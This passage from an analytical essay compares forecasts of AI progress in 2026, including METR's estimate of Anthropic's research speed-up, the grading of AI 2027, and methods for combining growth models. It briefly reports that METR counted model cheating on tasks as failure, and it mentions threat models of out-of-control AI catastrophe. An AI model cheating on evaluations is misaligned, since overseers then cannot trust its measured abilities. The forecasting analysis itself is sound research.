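The last row reaches well below the 95% interval because the interval assumes one form of analysis. At 1.1x, there would be almost no acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The acceleration estimate depends as much on the earlier pace as on the recent one. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. With that recent pace, an acceleration of 1.9x implies about 15 points a year before October 2025, while 1.4x implies about 21.

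The unreleased models also change the apparent shape of the trend. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The blog thezvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but that the internal ones rule this out. dprkay redrew METR's graph with different subsets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. dprkay suspects that two of the added points are other versions of models Anthropic had already released, so some of the points may not be independent.

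METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, progress isn't simply proportional to training compute, at least over a single year at one company. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, then by this estimate, without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

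Nobody ran Anthropic without AI for comparison, so this attribution is much weaker evidence than the benchmark trend. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff gave the estimates with little thought, and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

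Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a road map. That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions prevent other forecasters from back-testing METR's conclusion. METR adds that even the full evidence had several plausible interpretations.

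### Below two, or about two

Anthropic's own statements had been more cautious. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, while its report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5x.

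These figures are all compatible with METR's interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. The disagreement is largely about whether to report a figure above or below 2x, which the data can't settle, but it still has practical consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

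METR also acknowledges that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that it may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data on real work at OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the benchmark trends do.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger accepts that Anthropic sped up but doubts the cause. On the public Epoch index, OpenAI's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the industry has not doubled its pace twice to reach four times the original rate. Anthropic's speed-up may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

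This fits the lower estimate for all developers and is partly compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, but METR's evidence for that claim is mostly redacted. For now, the evidence for the doubling at Anthropic is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic got a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, its pace should stay near 29 points a year or fall. If AI is speeding up AI research, the pace should keep rising. For example, if the pace doubles with every 30 points gained, Anthropic's models would improve by about 48 points in the next year instead of 29.

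## 2026: published forecasts compared with results

Later results will show whether Anthropic's pace keeps rising. Many older forecasts have already reached their dates. Unlike hindcasts, they were made before the outcomes were known, so nobody could have adjusted them to match.

A handful of correlated outcomes provides little evidence about which form of model is right. Suppose a superexponential model gives each of 15 results a 50% probability, an exponential model gives each 40%, and all 15 occur. If the results are independent, they favour the superexponential model by 1.25^15, or about 28 to 1. If a single cause, such as a better training method, produced all of them, the ratio is only 1.25 to 1.

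### Panels that expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* refers to a September 2025 review in which the institute scored forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The participants included domain experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in previous forecasting contests. They forecast mid-2025 scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY (a reading test with long texts), and the date when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results.

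| Result by July 2025 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results weren't independent, since language models improved faster than expected after 2022 and that alone could account for all of them. Multiplying the probabilities, which gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, therefore overstates how badly they did. Both groups clearly underestimated progress, but the table is closer to evidence of one large error than of four separate ones.

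The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 the institute asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems of *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a competition programming benchmark. When the benchmark came out, the best model solved none of them. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

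The experts' 2030 forecast was reached within weeks, so it was probably too low, but the problem set is too small to show by how much. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post pointed out that it had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more of 15 about one time in six, and a lucky result was more likely because the question was about the best score from any model.

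Forecasts of METR's time horizon were too low. The panel's median forecast for the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes in May. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* extended METR's trend to the end of 2026 and got 3 hours at 80% success and 16 hours at 50%. Claude Mythos Preview reached both about eight months early. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours, and in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) she writes that this looked clearly too low by early March.

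These forecasters all knew METR's earlier trend, so their errors are related too. Their misses are consistent with the out-of-sample test of that trend, in which Claude Opus 4.6 was well above the trend line.

### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

In February 2026 the forecasters behind AI 2027 compared its predictions for 2025 with the record. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each result as a "pace of progress", where 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. A natural way to calculate this is:

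pace = months of the scenario covered / months elapsed

The scenario began in April 2025 and put the leading company's valuation at $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, so about two and a half months of the scenario took about six months, or roughly 0.4 times the scenario's pace. This is close to Lifland's figure of 0.44 for valuation.

| Measure | Pace |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizon, against the original model | 1.04 |
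| 80% time horizon, against the faulty published chart | 0.66 |
| Leading company's revenue | about 1.16 |
| Leading company's valuation | 0.44 |
| AI's speedup of AI research | 0.17 |

Lifland says that revenue and valuation averaged 0.80, and the revenue figure is derived from that average. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace. Averaging across categories like these gives an overall pace of 58% to 66%, and the forecasters settled on about 65%.

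Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The forecasters sensibly rejected this approach because seven of the 15 concern computing power, and their main uncertainty is how much capability a given amount of computing power will produce. If those seven were exactly on pace, the other eight averaged only 53%.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than on most of the other measures. AI 2027 predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The grading used an actual score of 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points, or 19% of the predicted rise. The comparison depends on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. With extra attempts, Claude Sonnet 4 had reached 80.2% in May 2025, which would be 63% of the predicted rise. The comparison also depends on the starting score. A commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, puts the best score at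 AI 2027's publication at about 64%. A rise from there to 75% would be 52% of the rise needed to reach 85%.

The lowest figure in the table, 0.17, is also the hardest to interpret. The blog Second Thoughts argued that the 65% average was too generous because AI's speedup of research is the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. For example, suppose they had believed AI sped up research by 10% in April 2025 and predicted 20% a year later. If they now think the true figures were 2% and 12%, the speedup grew by the ten points they predicted, but it is only two points above their original 10% estimate, which gives a pace of 0.2.

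His explanation is fair, but the forecasters were still wrong about the level. Little here can be tested, because both the old and the new starting points are estimates.

### Grading one's own forecast

In July the forecasters revised the overall pace to about 75%, and in August AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may come from real changes, such as revenue moving further ahead and valuation going from a pace of 0.44 to roughly on trend within a few months. A company's official valuation jumps when it raises money, so the valuation pace at any cut-off date depends heavily on whether a funding round has just closed.

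But the August grading also used a different set of predictions. The forecasters removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, left out China's computing power for lack of data, and split the research speedup into two measures. Dropping SWE-bench Verified would raise the average even if nothing had happened since February. Retiring stale predictions is reasonable, but a reader can't treat the move from 65% to 70–90% as an acceleration unless both dates are graded on the same list.

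Their biggest error concerned public attention to AI, which a survey showed wasn't rising as the scenario had predicted. The forecasters wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than a year before. A commenter replied that people who work on AI mostly meet others who care about it, and trusted the survey more than the forecasters' impression. One of the forecasters agreed that outsiders should trust the survey more if they had no other evidence. He also thought the measure perhaps shouldn't count towards the pace of AI progress, because public attention doesn't make models improve faster. I think that is right, though forecasters should exclude a measure before they see its result.

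Qualitative predictions leave even more room for judgement. AI 2027 predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind the leading American ones in mid-2026. AI Futures Project (2026) cites a gap of about seven months on its blog and about four months in another copy of the same update, and calls the prediction basically right in both. Both figures are close to six months, so the verdict is defensible, but nobody had set an acceptable margin of error in advance. The forecasters conceded a miss on the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, in which China consolidates its AI projects.

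There is little sign that the forecasters graded themselves generously overall. In autumn 2025, an outsider's *Checking in on AI-2027* estimated that actual progress was only about a month behind the scenario after six months, or about 83% of the predicted pace. The forecasters also published their spreadsheet and the less flattering of their two averages. The larger problem is that they chose the measures, weights and exclusions themselves, and different reasonable choices change the result by 20 points or more.

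### A delay or a different curve

The forecasters use the pace to adjust their dates. At a pace of 65%, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32, which puts coding automation in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, coding automation would come in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the February estimate to mid-2028 for coding automation and mid-2030 for superintelligence.

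Dividing by the pace assumes that events will follow the scenario's curve, stretched in time. If the curve is wrong, the pace won't stay constant. For example, the original superexponential has a first doubling of 4.5 months and makes each later one 10% shorter. If horizons instead keep doubling every 4.5 months, the pace will fall after the first doubling.

| Months elapsed | Doublings so far | Scenario months covered | Pace |
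|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 8.6 | 95% |
| 18 | 4 | 15.5 | 86% |
| 36 | 8 | 25.6 | 71% |
| 54 | 12 | 32.3 | 60% |

After nine months, roughly the period of the February grading, the wrong curve still scores 95%, and at 18 months it scores 86%. The scenario never arrives in this example, because an exponential never reaches an infinite horizon, but a forecaster who sees the 86% might conclude that the scenario is running 14% slow and will arrive a little late.

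A steady pace would therefore support the explanation that progress is delayed, while a falling pace would be evidence against the forecast curve. The published grades rose, but the list of predictions also changed, so the grades can't show which explanation is right.

The meaning of "on pace" depends on the model. A central version of the original model in which coding is automated in March 2027 puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks at the end of 2026. The newer AI Futures Model, with settings chosen by hand to match the scenario's speed, puts it at about a year, roughly 17 times as long. Going from METR's May measurement of about 3 hours to three working weeks would take five doublings in less than eight months, so even the original version's lower figure could well prove too high. The forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be highly confident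 whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

A Redwood Research post shows how to make such a forecast easier to refute. Anthropic had said it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. The post gave this about a 6% chance, set July 2027 as the deadline after which the forecast would count as false, and worked backwards to earlier checkpoints. If the forecast was on track, AI should succeed more often than not by March 2026 at engineering tasks inside Anthropic that take a person a day, and by June at tasks that take two weeks. The post suggests that outsiders test this by halving METR's 50% time horizon to allow for the messiness of company work.

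That rule halves Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon to 8 hours, which roughly meets the March checkpoint because Anthropic was using the model internally from late February. The June checkpoint required a METR horizon of about 160 hours. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol that month at 11.3 hours, counting cheating as failure. Progress was faster than METR's old trend but fell far short of the path to Anthropic's date. This result also depends on the guess that company tasks are only twice as hard as METR's.

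### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly data for January to July on how often AI agents used by its staff succeeded at tasks of different lengths. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini Argon model, and OpenAI extended its series in November. Naam uses these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to estimate an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

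Naam compares them with the horizons expected from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where five points have corresponded to about one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The expected horizons are 41 times longer than the real one at Google and 33 times longer at OpenAI. For the original AI 2027 scenario, the factor is over 100. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implies, so the gap is widening.

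This is the best public evidence on whether benchmark forecasts also hold for AI research, and it deserves more weight than another benchmark would. But part of the gap comes from several differences between the two measures.

The longer horizons are extrapolated from an index of general capability, not measured. Multiplying out Naam's ratios gives about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google. An error of five index points would halve or double either estimate.

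The human times probably also measure different things. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, while a company's researchers know their own code. Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster than METR's figure, but argues that the gap is larger than that. Dividing the gap by ten leaves about 3x at OpenAI and 4x at Google, which is much smaller than the headline gap. Dividing by five leaves 7x and 8x.

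Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as stated, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. Suppose β = 1 in METR's formula, so that the 80% horizon is normally a quarter of the 50% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the model has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon halves. If 15% are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to a quarter of its original length, while the 50% horizon falls by only about 30%, so the 50% horizon would make a more reliable comparison. If 20% are impossible, the model can't reach 80% overall on tasks of any length. Naam raised OpenAI's reported figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and says that uncertainty about this adjustment doesn't change his conclusions much. But changing the allowance by a few percentage points can halve or double the 80% horizon.

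Naam's claim about how fast real horizons grow matters more than his claim about their level. At one doubling every four months, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 20 months of delay. Naam himself notes that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. But if real horizons grow more slowly than benchmark ones, the delay gets longer every year and the forecasts have the wrong growth rate.

Four months of data can't establish Naam's claim about the slope. At the benchmark pace, the horizon should have doubled once between June and October, and one missing doubling is hard to distinguish from noise or from a change in what people ask the agents to do. Staff who trust a better model may give it vaguer and harder tasks, which would hold down its success rate while it improves. They could also learn to avoid tasks it tends to fail, which would push the rate up. OpenAI also changed its method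 with the November release. Naam could be right, but showing it would take another year of figures based on a fixed method.

Replies have added little so far. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* endorses the argument without testing it. METR's November update shows improvement on work whose answers can be checked automatically, so it does not answer Naam's main objection. A METR report of 24 November covers a faster improvement in how well OpenAI's models predict text. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) says that OpenAI's recovery from two years of failed attempts to scale up pretraining could explain most of that improvement. Neither METR report measures success on a company's everyday research tasks.

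### Forecasting the score and forecasting the work

A forecast of useful work based on a benchmark has two parts:

real horizon = benchmark horizon / gap

A forecaster can predict METR's time horizons correctly and still be badly wrong about how well AI does workplace tasks. Critics had long doubted that the gap between performance on METR's tasks and performance at work was small. In May 2026, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time isn't reliability and that METR's chart covers only software. METR's 80% horizons also came in ahead of the trend, which answers part of his first objection but not his second. Lee notes that workplace tasks, unlike METR's, are often linked to other tasks, have goals that change along the way, and end without agreement on whether the work was good.

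The AI 2027 forecast did include a gap of 20x, since Lifland equated 10 years on METR's tasks with six months of real work. Naam's gaps of 33x and 41x are at most about twice as large, though he and Lifland were describing tasks of different lengths. Naam's data are therefore stronger evidence against the published charts than against the forecast behind them. They are also stronger evidence against the factor of two that Redwood Research used for company tasks than against the forecast, unless most of the difference comes from how the companies define a task's length.

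Other measures of real use show the opposite. Forecasters in a 2025 public survey slightly overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Cotra scored her own answers to that survey on her blog Planned Obsolescence and found that her benchmark forecasts were also somewhat high and her revenue forecasts much too low. Kokotajlo treats revenue as fairly direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world, and AI 2027's revenue forecast was too low.

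Second Thoughts, by contrast, describes the same revenue, about $60 billion a year at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, as extraordinary for such a new technology but low for systems as capable as the benchmarks suggest. Both interpretations are possible because revenue also depends on prices, how much computing power companies reserve for customers, and how many businesses have started using AI. Revenue can rise tenfold while the longest task an agent can finish hardly changes, if many people buy help with short tasks.

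How close a forecast is to coming true also depends on how success is defined. Redwood Research expected that by early 2027 AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take one of the company's engineers a full working day. If β = 1 for OpenAI's tasks, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about an hour, three doublings short of a working day. If real tasks of the same length vary more in difficulty, so that β = 0.5, it implies over four hours, less than one doubling short. OpenAI's success rates for longer tasks would be a better test than either conversion. If OpenAI keeps publishing them using the same method, forecasters can predict the benchmark horizon and the gap separately and see which they got wrong.

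## 2026: how forecasters publish disagreement between models

Forecasters have to decide what to publish even when the data don't show which growth curve is right or how much benchmarks overstate AI performance on real work. The format they choose affects how much of this structural uncertainty readers see.

### One model with caveats

The simplest choice is to publish one model and describe its weaknesses in words. METR did this with its straight-line trend, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers has published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model small enough to check by hand. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at an AI company, and assumes that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant rate:

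months to go = D × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

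The main advantage of a model like this is that readers can put in their own numbers. Raising the target from 20x to 32x, the figure from the full AI Futures Model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The date depends much more on present uplift. Anthropic's staff put it at 4x in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from METR's trial with developers, as roughly a lower bound, which would delay the date to spring 2030.

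Verbal caveats are less useful because they leave the date unchanged. The forecasters say they expect the doubling time to shrink, but a reader can't tell from this whether the model's date is two months or a year too late.

### Results side by side

Forecasters can also run several models and publish every result. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) did this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, five days after METR's study of Anthropic. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

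| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
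| Davidson's toy model, if better software alone can keep progress accelerating | some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Readers of a list like this can ignore any method they distrust. For instance, someone who thinks staff exaggerate their own speed-up can cross out the second row. The fourth row has two dates, one for the case where the staff estimates are accurate and one for the case where AI gave no meaningful help until a year ago.

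The dates span only about 16 months, which makes the forecast look more certain than it is. Most of the methods rely on information from Anthropic, so an error there would change several dates at once. Outsiders can't check much of that information. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra, who now works at METR, agrees that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

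The February 2027 median in the last row describes only simulated futures in which, by November, AI has made progress at least 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying a speed-up of that size. In August, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, or fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulated futures.

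Discarding runs that don't match new evidence is sound if the model has the right form. But a result that the model gave less than a 4% chance is also evidence that the form is wrong. If it is wrong, the surviving runs may have reached 1.7x for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues accept that the model was wrong and list possible explanations, without reaching a strong conclusion. When they also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2x to 1.7x is slower than the growth in most runs that reach 1.7x.

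### A weighted mixture

A planner often needs one probability for each date. Forecasters can provide it with a mixture, which is a weighted average of the models' probabilities, as Cotra did with her biological anchors. In August the AI Futures Project mixed three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue, of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder requires.

Each forecaster chose his own weights, and all gave the most weight to uplift. They explained that they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an automated coder would bring than of what time horizon or revenue it would have, and that uplift probably follows an exponential trend more closely than time horizon does. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability.

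A mixture also shows how much of the total uncertainty comes from the choice of model. If model i has weight wᵢ, mean date mᵢ and standard deviation sᵢ, and m is the mean of the mixture, then:

variance = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ² + Σ wᵢ × (mᵢ − m)²

The first sum is the average uncertainty within the models, and the second is the disagreement between them. The example in the table uses numbers from *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* and gives equal weight to the paper's straight line and quadratic curve. Each curve's date is assumed to be normally distributed, so its 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide.

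| Date when the time horizon reaches | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the straight line's interval | 14 months | 28 months |
| Width of the quadratic's interval | 19 months | 44 months |
| Standard deviations | 3.6 and 4.8 months | 7.1 and 11.2 months |
| Distance between the means | 10 months | 31 months |
| Average variance inside the curves | 18 | 89 |
| Variance between the curves | 25 | 240 |
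| Share due to the choice of curve | 58% | 73% |

When two curves have equal weight, the variance between them is the square of half the distance between their means. This is 5² = 25 for the one-month horizon and 15.5², or about 240, for the 125-year horizon, which makes up 25/43 and 240/329 of the total variance, respectively.

An interval from one curve leaves out the disagreement between models. For the 125-year horizon, the straight line's 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033. If the quadratic is equally likely to be right, that interval has about a 50% chance of containing the true date. A 95% interval that weights the two curves equally runs from about June 2028 to July 2033, more than twice as wide. Even this interval is too narrow, because the reanalysis treats the times humans take on METR's tasks as exactly known.

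The calculation is rough, because the quadratic's interval runs from 17 months before its mean to 27 months after. But the result doesn't require exactly equal weights. The choice of curve still accounts for 70% of the variance in the 125-year date with 80% of the weight on the straight line, and for 58% with 80% on the quadratic.

The choice of candidate models matters more. The post gives the example of a believer in superexponential growth who splits the weight equally between the quadratic and the power law. The two models' mean dates for the 125-year horizon are only six months apart, so the choice between them contributes about 6% of the variance. A mixture can therefore make structural uncertainty look small only because the forecaster has left out the models that disagree.

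The saturating curve almost never reaches 125 years, so a mixture that includes it has no useful mean date. If all four curves get equal weight, the chance of ever reaching 125 years is close to 75%, and the median is about a year later than with the other three curves alone. The mean can mislead even without the saturating curve. An equal mixture of the straight line and the quadratic has a mean around April 2031, which falls in the dip between their two peaks and before the straight line's interval begins.

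### Where the weights come from

Equal weights are a sensible default when forecasters have no good reason to prefer one model, and in economics simple averages of forecasts have often been hard to beat. But the result depends on whether the forecaster counts similar models separately. With the straight line and the quadratic, half the weight goes to an upward bend. Adding the power law raises that to two thirds, although it may be little more than another version of the quadratic.

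Bayesian model averaging learns the weights from the data:

wᵢ = pᵢ × Lᵢ / Σ pⱼ × Lⱼ

Here pᵢ is the weight given to model i before looking at the data. Lᵢ is its marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the observed data, averaged over the parameter values that seemed plausible beforehand. This averaging penalises flexible models that could have fitted almost any data.

Stacking also uses past data but scores the combination instead of each model separately. It sets the weights so that the mixture predicts held-out results as well as possible.

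Bayesian model averaging and stacking can give very different weights. Suppose model A gives a probability of 0.8 to 51 of 100 independent results and 0.2 to the other 49, while model B does the reverse. Neither model has parameters to fit, and they start with equal weights. A gives the higher probability to two more results than B does, and each of those two multiplies the odds in A's favour by four. Bayesian model averaging therefore favours A by 16 to 1 and gives it 94% of the weight. Stacking gives A 52%, because a nearly even mixture predicts the whole set much better than either model does alone.

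Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true. As data accumulate, it puts nearly all the weight on whichever model comes closest to the past data, even if all of them are wrong. Stacking doesn't assume that any model is true, but if every model leaves out a coming slowdown in the growth of computing power, any mixture of them will leave it out too.

Neither method helps much with METR's data. The four curves' leave-one-out scores differ by at most about 6 points. Forecasters sometimes turn these scores into weights as if they were marginal likelihoods. A 6-point gap then gives the best curve about 400 times the weight of the worst, and the 3-point gap on the longer record gives it 20 times.

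These ratios look decisive only because the calculation treats more than 1,000 attempts as independent evidence, when many come from the same AI model or the same task. If the attempts contain a tenth as much independent information as the calculation assumes, the 6-point gap shrinks to 0.6 and the ratio to 1.8. Stacking has a related problem when all the curves predict the held-out results about equally well and do well on mostly the same ones. Every mixture then scores about the same, so noise largely determines the weights.

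Leave-one-out scores hardly test a growth curve. In a forecast of 2032, the weights given to different models should come from back-tests that predict several years ahead, but METR's record is too short to provide many. For now, forecasters have to base the weights mostly on arguments about what drives progress.

### Named forecasters who adjust the model

The AI Futures Project makes these judgements openly. Its forecasters share a model, but each sets his own parameters and then adjusts the output for whatever he thinks the model leaves out. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. These are the adjusted forecasts from August:

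| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters disagree far more about how late an automated coder might arrive than about how soon. Their 10% dates are only five months apart, while their 90% dates are 40 years apart. Averaging their probabilities equally would give about a 66% chance by January 2030, but would hide that Kokotajlo puts it at nearly 90% and Lifland at 50%.

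The update also explains the adjustments. Halstead found the model too confident and cut its chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the AI 2027 forecast and thinks the adjusted version has held up better than the model's output. He adjusted less this time because he considers the new model better tested.

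Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because events had moved at about 75% of the pace in AI 2027, and he became slightly more confident because the three methods gave similar dates. The extra confidence is hard to justify, because the methods set the compute requirement differently but share much of the rest of the model, and Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three. If each date had a standard error of 12 months, averaging the three would reduce the error to 7 months if their errors were independent, but only to 11 months if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

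The forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their views. They tried to set the parameters before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model when he set his for the full one. Less than three months later, METR reported results that were unexpected under their model, which suggests that the agreement was weak evidence of accuracy.

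The case for adjusting a model by judgement is that every model leaves something out. The AI Futures Project argued in December 2025 that intuition improves as forecasters learn more facts and weigh more arguments, while a quantitative model helps them combine more considerations than they could keep in mind at once. Publishing the model's output and the adjustment separately would also let readers check, over time, whether the adjustments improve the forecasts.

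A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether colleagues who share a model but publish diverging forecasts were failing to persuade each other. The question is fair, because people with the same evidence should be able to say what they still disagree about. But an agreed number would not remove the disagreement, and it would prevent anyone from scoring each forecaster separately. For example, if there is no automated coder by April 2030, that will be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's August forecast but very weak evidence against Lifland's.

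Forecasters also need to state clearly what their dates assume. In August the forecasters decided that their dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, without delays such as a government slowdown. Their supporting documents had implied that earlier forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the forecasters had been assuming there would be none. Part of the change in the forecasts since April could therefore come from a change in the question.

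By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. In August, Kokotajlo had given the earliest forecast among them, a 50% chance before 2029. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that METR's report should shorten forecasts but puts the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50%. The two sides disagree much less than a headline date of 2027 might suggest, and readers can see this only because both gave probabilities.

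### Scenarios without probabilities

Governments tend to prefer scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible on current evidence.

The scenarios also appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), an evidence review for which 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative. According to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the scenarios range from AI reaching a plateau and staying unreliable to AI matching or surpassing people at remote work and pursuing broad goals on its own.

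The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* defends the format by describing scenarios as a tool for finding policies that work in many possible futures, not as predictions. If a policy works in all four scenarios, governments don't need to agree on how likely each scenario is. Leaving out the odds also avoids presenting a guess as a measurement, and probably makes it easier for many countries to accept one text.

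Calling scenarios "plausible" without giving their probabilities is less helpful when a policy is worthwhile in only one of them. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and prevents a loss of $20 million, but only if progress accelerates. It is worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above 5%. If the loss is $2 million, the chance has to be above 50%. Knowing that acceleration is "plausible" might be enough to decide in the first case, but not in the second.

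Scenarios that range from stalling to acceleration are also hard to score, because almost any outcome will match one of them. A later set, the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, states that capabilities will continue to increase and that AI will likely be more autonomous by 2030. That seems to leave less room for a plateau than the OECD's set, but without probabilities, readers can't tell how much the two sets disagree.

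### Publishing the structure

Readers can check a model's structure only if its makers publish it. An earlier essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, argued that analysts of AI risk criticised each other's numbers much more readily than the structure connecting them. It urged analysts to publish their models' structure along with their estimates, and readers to look for hidden assumptions.

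The essay tested the point on a 2021 model by Joseph Carlsmith that multiplies the probabilities of six steps leading to a catastrophe. The product is the chance that all six eventually happen, ignoring anything that might happen first. In the essay's version, the steps take time, so researchers might solve the problem of controlling AI before the catastrophe, or another disaster might come first. This change lowered the estimated risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

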